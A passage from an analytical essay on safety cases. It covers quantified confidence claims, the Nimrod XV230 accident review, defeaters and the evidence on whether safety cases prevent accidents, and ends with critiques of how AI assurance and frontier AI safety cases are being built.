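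Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be especially hard to achieve when people have to judge uncertain future outcomes. They tried using language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on much the same text could all make the same mistake.

A figure for CF1 also means little without a stated period. If the chance of a lapse is the same every year, a 5% doubt over 20 years is about 0.26% a year. A doubt of 1% a year would grow to 18% over the same period. Few people could reliably distinguish 0.26% from 1% by judgement, but the difference determines whether the total for C1 is respectable.

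Shorter periods make the number more meaningful. Bloomfield and Rushby use them to explain how regulators can approve a new type of aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, even though the fleet may eventually make more than 100 million. At first, the regulators need confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a critical failure, that experience supports a forecast for the next period, when the fleet will be larger.

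The statistical model requires at least 90% confidence beforehand that the system has no dangerous fault, and a record covering more than a tenth of the total demands in the forecast. On that basis, 200 glovebox missions without a critical failure could support a forecast to just short of mission 2,000. If the record were still free of critical failures at that point, it could support a forecast to nearly mission 20,000.

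This works only while the missions and the glovebox stay much the same, and it doesn't work for attacks, because they don't happen at random. For a frozen model, a claim of 95% confidence for the next six months, reviewed twice a year, could have a reasonable basis, but the same figure for 20 years would mostly reflect the author's level of worry.

Practitioners are generally sceptical of such numbers. Of the 19 whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, and only two had used them on a real system. One concern was that managers would trust a baseless figure just because it was a number. The participant with a positive opinion found that experts gave more useful estimates when they could react to a starting number. Bloomfield and Rushby are closer to the sceptics than their formulas suggest, because they leave the final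 decision to people's judgement of the whole case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod, XV230, over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his finding that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

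Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, that the manufacturers wrote the Nimrod's safety case without involving the aircrew or engineers at the aircraft's base, few of whom knew it existed. He said the manufacturers left 40% of the risks open or without proper controls, including the one that destroyed XV230.

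Haddon-Cave's most serious general criticism is that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, when they should ask why it might not be. This applies to the published nuclear diagram, in which every claim favours the system and there is no place for counterarguments. An engineer whose job is to support "System S is acceptably safe" will naturally look for support. Haddon-Cave agreed with two York researchers, McDermid and Kelly, that a case should argue that the risks are controlled and show where they need more work.

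One remedy is to have other people attack the case. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters. One said that their organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product, but the first time it used defeaters, it found about 25 new problems, roughly a dozen of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it is good evidence that defeaters can find real faults. It is also evidence that a conscientious team can miss such faults in case after case.

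The people writing a case could still choose defeaters they know they can answer, so Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws. For the glovebox, the outsiders might include a criticality specialist and one of the technicians who now do the work by hand.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly, but he wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the operators, and renamed "risk cases". Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the Ministry of Defence's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, though the ministry later rejected risk cases. ONR has included his list of shortcomings in its guidance to inspectors, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on such pitfalls.

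He also criticised military safety cases for describing old aircraft as they were designed and ignoring their age. The time split helps because CF1 requires the licensee to discuss ageing. But a careless author could cite 30 years of successful flying as support for CF1, which is much the same mistake as assuming the aircraft is "safe anyway".

### Neat diagrams and weak evidence

Haddon-Cave described safety case diagrams several yards long and warned that complexity can give false comfort. Kelly had already called this "the illusion of pictures". His example was a box containing the claim that engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, with a reference to a hazard log. A reader who doesn't open the log may never learn that its contents are less clear-cut than the claim.

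Weak evidence can be just as hard to spot in a long prose report. One practitioner told Diemert and colleagues that safety information about a system had been spread over hundreds of pages, and that the assurance case connected each piece of evidence to an argument. With those connections, a reviewer can at least find the evidence for a particular claim and judge it.

Software checks don't replace that judgement. When the prototype described by Bloomfield and colleagues checks whether an argument is logically valid, it considers only whether evidence is present, not how good it is. It also accepts each argument step unless someone attaches a defeater. A diagram with no defeaters could mean that the case is excellent or that nobody has examined it. A record of who looked for defeaters, and for how long, would help an inspector tell which.

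### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Sujan et al. (2016) report criticism that safety cases encourage a "tick-box" approach, and that there is little evidence that they are effective as a regulatory tool. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that she gave no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. He regulated offshore safety for the UK government and helped develop its safety case regime, so he is hardly neutral. But he concedes that there have been few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, and many other things affect them. Counting everyday injuries doesn't solve the problem, because a company that is good at preventing falls can still be bad at preventing explosions.

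Wilkinson's best general evidence in favour of safety cases is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. It found "good support" for the view that the UK's safety case regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically before preparing a case. But the literature Vectra reviewed was about perceived benefits, and opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed.

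The Nimrod safety case is the strongest evidence against the argument. It shows that a safety case can reassure people about a dangerous aircraft, but one bad example cannot establish whether safety cases do more harm than good on average.

Researchers have also studied safety cases in hospitals. THIS Institute describes an evaluation of a programme in nine UK hospitals, which drew on 13 safety cases and 143 interviews. These sources can show what people wrote in the safety cases and how they used them. To find out whether the safety cases reduced harm to patients, researchers would also need outcomes from comparable hospitals without them.

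There is reasonable support for the claim that preparing a case helps people find hazards, but very little for the claim that it reduces major accidents. Wilkinson points out that it is just as hard to prove that a prescriptive rule prevented an accident. Either way, a regulator's confidence in the glovebox has to come from the walls, the tests and the people who tried to find fault with them, not from the licensee having arranged the evidence under C1.

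### Two recent critiques of AI assurance

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or fail to explain its claims to the public and others. They direct these warnings mainly at the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments. Bloomfield helped write the 2021 templates, so the nuclear structure already includes some of what he and Rushby recommend.

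They think these frameworks focus too much on catastrophes and malicious users. Minor risks can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system. C1 has a similar weakness because it covers one system at a time. Suppose a waste-sorting model makes a small but consistent error that is acceptable at one site. If twenty sites send their waste to the same store, all twenty versions of C1 could be true while the store receives an unacceptable total of missorted waste. Someone has to write requirements for the combined effect.

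Bloomfield and Rushby also say that developers define the system too narrowly. Their complaint applies less to the nuclear structure, where S includes people and surroundings.

Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism of techniques is more damaging. Because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works, developers rely on random tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and checks with altered inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these give very low confidence without a theory connecting what the tests measure to what people need to know. This objection applies to the weld system, whose case depends heavily on the model's test results. It applies much less to the glovebox, because mechanics provides a well-tested theory connecting the speed of an arm to the force on a wall.

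They would also like decision-makers to ask how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. The published structure has no claim about either question. A 10% doubt about C1 matters less for an advisory system that staff can switch off than for one whose failure could contaminate a building for decades. The licensee can address some of this in R, for example by requiring a tested plan for cleaning up a leak.

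Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators explain their decision in a short "sentencing statement" that sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how frontier AI developers and researchers have adapted safety cases. They mainly object that most of this work starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to deploy because tests found no serious problem. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. They want AI safety cases to begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

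CF1 meets half of this demand, since it runs until disposal. The other half is a fair criticism of the nuclear diagram, which has no claim about development. A licensee could support CD1 entirely with tests of a model it bought already trained. The diagram could easily include a claim below CD1 about how the developers chose the data and trained the model. But good development practice is weaker evidence for a trained model than for an engine, and Feakins and colleagues give that difference too little weight.

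They also object that the frontier cyber template gives no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the unexplained step from CR1 to SR1 in the nuclear diagram.

Advocates of safety cases for frontier AI often cite their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this argument fails if AI developers borrow the name but not the methods. They are right, though the argument would be fairly weak even if developers copied every method, because little is known about the effect of safety cases on accidents.

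Feakins and colleagues discuss another critic, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on whether the team collected the evidence before or after it settled on the conclusion. An inspector can get some idea of which came first from the dated record of defeaters. If the record covers three years and no defeater ever led to a change in the system or the argument, the team probably didn't look very hard for them.
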